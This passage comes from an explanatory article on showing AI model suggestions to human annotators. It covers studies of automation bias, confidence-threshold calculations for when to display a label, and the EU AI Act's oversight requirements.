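| **Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict** | 86% | about 43% |

The quotations helped raters when the model was right (p = 0.009) and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Overall, raters who saw them judged 73.3% of these sentences correctly, compared with 67% to 69% for those working unassisted (the paper's figures for this group differ slightly). The fullest displays helped more when the model was right, but they did enough harm when it was wrong to offset most of the gain.

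A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only quotations have evidence to work from but must still reach a verdict themselves. Selecting the quotations seems to matter, because showing raters the search results alone made no clear difference. Showing them a pair of opposing arguments, one for each verdict, made no clear difference either.

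This design suits tasks that depend on facts outside the text being annotated. Film-review annotators would gain little from it, since all the evidence is already in the review.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, those working alone were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and showing them the model's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004). A project that tests a display on new annotators should therefore test it again after they gain experience.

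### Two candidate answers, or one task in parts

A model can show annotators two possible answers instead of hiding its answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They focused on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

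The two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on the others (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues describe this as evidence of overreliance. It isn't overreliance by Jain and colleagues' standard, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help. Still, most of the gain came from people adopting the model's right answers, and the second candidate did little to help them catch its wrong ones. One reason may be that participants favoured whichever answer came first, even when the second was correct.

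For other participants, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts on average. They answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers. With this method, Xu and colleagues did not see the same difference between questions the model had got right and wrong. They suggest that people were less inclined to defer because they had not seen the model's answers. But they also report that participants saw its proposed answers to the parts, so the reason is unclear.

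Dividing the question worked well only when the parts made sense separately. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It made no difference on the deception tasks and reduced accuracy by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of these figures comes from 30 questions at most. In the deception tasks, people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but the model divided the conversation by subject, producing questions about gardening advice, for example, and none about the AI's behaviour. A project manager dividing a task would therefore do better to write the parts herself, or at least check that they together cover the original question.

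### Working out when a suggestion should appear

In a hypothetical example, a model assigns one of two labels to each of 1,000 items. It is confident on 600, of which it labels 95% correctly, and uncertain on 400, of which it labels 60% correctly. Annotators working alone give the same label as the model on 80% of the items it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. When they can see its label, these rates rise to 92% and 50%.

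By the accuracy equation given earlier, showing the label changes their accuracy by

12a − 20(1 − a) percentage points

where a is the model's accuracy on the items in question. On the confident items this is 11.4 − 1.0, a gain of 10.4 points. On the uncertain ones it is 7.2 − 8.0, a loss of 0.8. The gain and loss balance when

a = 20 ÷ (12 + 20) = 0.625

so the label should appear only where the model is right more than 62.5% of the time. The general rule is to divide the rise in following wrong labels by the sum of the two rises. A more persuasive display will have a higher threshold if it mainly increases the copying of errors, and a lower one if it mainly helps people accept right labels.

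The manager can also leave some items to the model altogether:

| Who labels the items | Correct labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **Annotators alone** | 781 |
| **Model alone** | 810 |
| **Annotators, with the model's label on every item** | 840 |
| **Annotators, with the model's label on confident items only** | 843 |
| **Model on confident items, annotators alone on uncertain ones** | 874 |

Hiding the model's uncertain labels from annotators gains only three correct labels. Letting the model label the items it is confident about gains another 31 and saves annotators from reading 600 items. To improve on the model's confident labels, annotators would have to reject the wrong ones more than 19 times as often as the right ones. Here they reject 50% of the wrong labels and 8% of the right ones, or about six times as often.

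Jain and colleagues tried the same division of labour. Their model classified 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly. When the majority vote of unassisted raters replaced its prediction wherever its confidence was 62% or lower, accuracy rose to 89.3%. When raters could see the quotations, it reached 91.3%. Both gains are probably slightly overstated. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, and some of the raters who saw the quotations may have had practice from earlier rounds. In the later experiment, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

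Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, another study of fact-checking. The best policy they found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

All of this depends on a confidence score that separates easy items from hard ones. Across all of Xu and colleagues' tasks, dividing the questions by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

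The rates in the example are invented. Real rates will differ between confident and uncertain items because some of the items the model is uncertain about are also hard for people. A manager can measure the rates by comparing assisted and unassisted annotators, as described earlier, separately for confident and uncertain items. The 2020 Mechanical Turk experiment suggests that separate measurements are worthwhile, since the model's output helped on the more certain reviews and did harm on the others.

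The policy that produces the most correct labels also leaves all 30 of the model's confident errors in place. Testing the model on those labels would make it appear 84% accurate instead of 81%. For test data, people who cannot see the model's labels should therefore also label a random sample of the confident items.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A film-review classifier is not a high-risk system. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, limitations and human oversight arrangements.

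*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists some of Article 14's main requirements for the people who oversee the system. These people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for these systems will now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For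 AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The experiments suggest that a provider won't satisfy both articles by showing people as much as possible about each output. Jain and colleagues' raters could interpret the model's verdict most fully when they also saw its reasoning, but they copied the most errors in that condition. Much of the information Article 13 requires is about the whole system, so a provider can give it before anyone sees a particular output. The forecasting experiments suggest that it is especially useful to say what information the system does not take into account.

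Awareness of automation bias also protects people less than might be expected. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the model's evidence could be misleading and its verdict wrong, but the raters still copied its mistakes. Vicente and Matute's warnings helped, but the people who received them were still less accurate than those working alone. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording of Article 14 while leaving people nearly as likely to approve a wrong decision.

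A provider who wants human oversight to work would have to test it on cases with known answers. If people who see the system's output make the same mistakes as the system much more often than people who don't, the provider could have people record their own decision before the output appears, or show them the evidence without the system's verdict, and then repeat the test.
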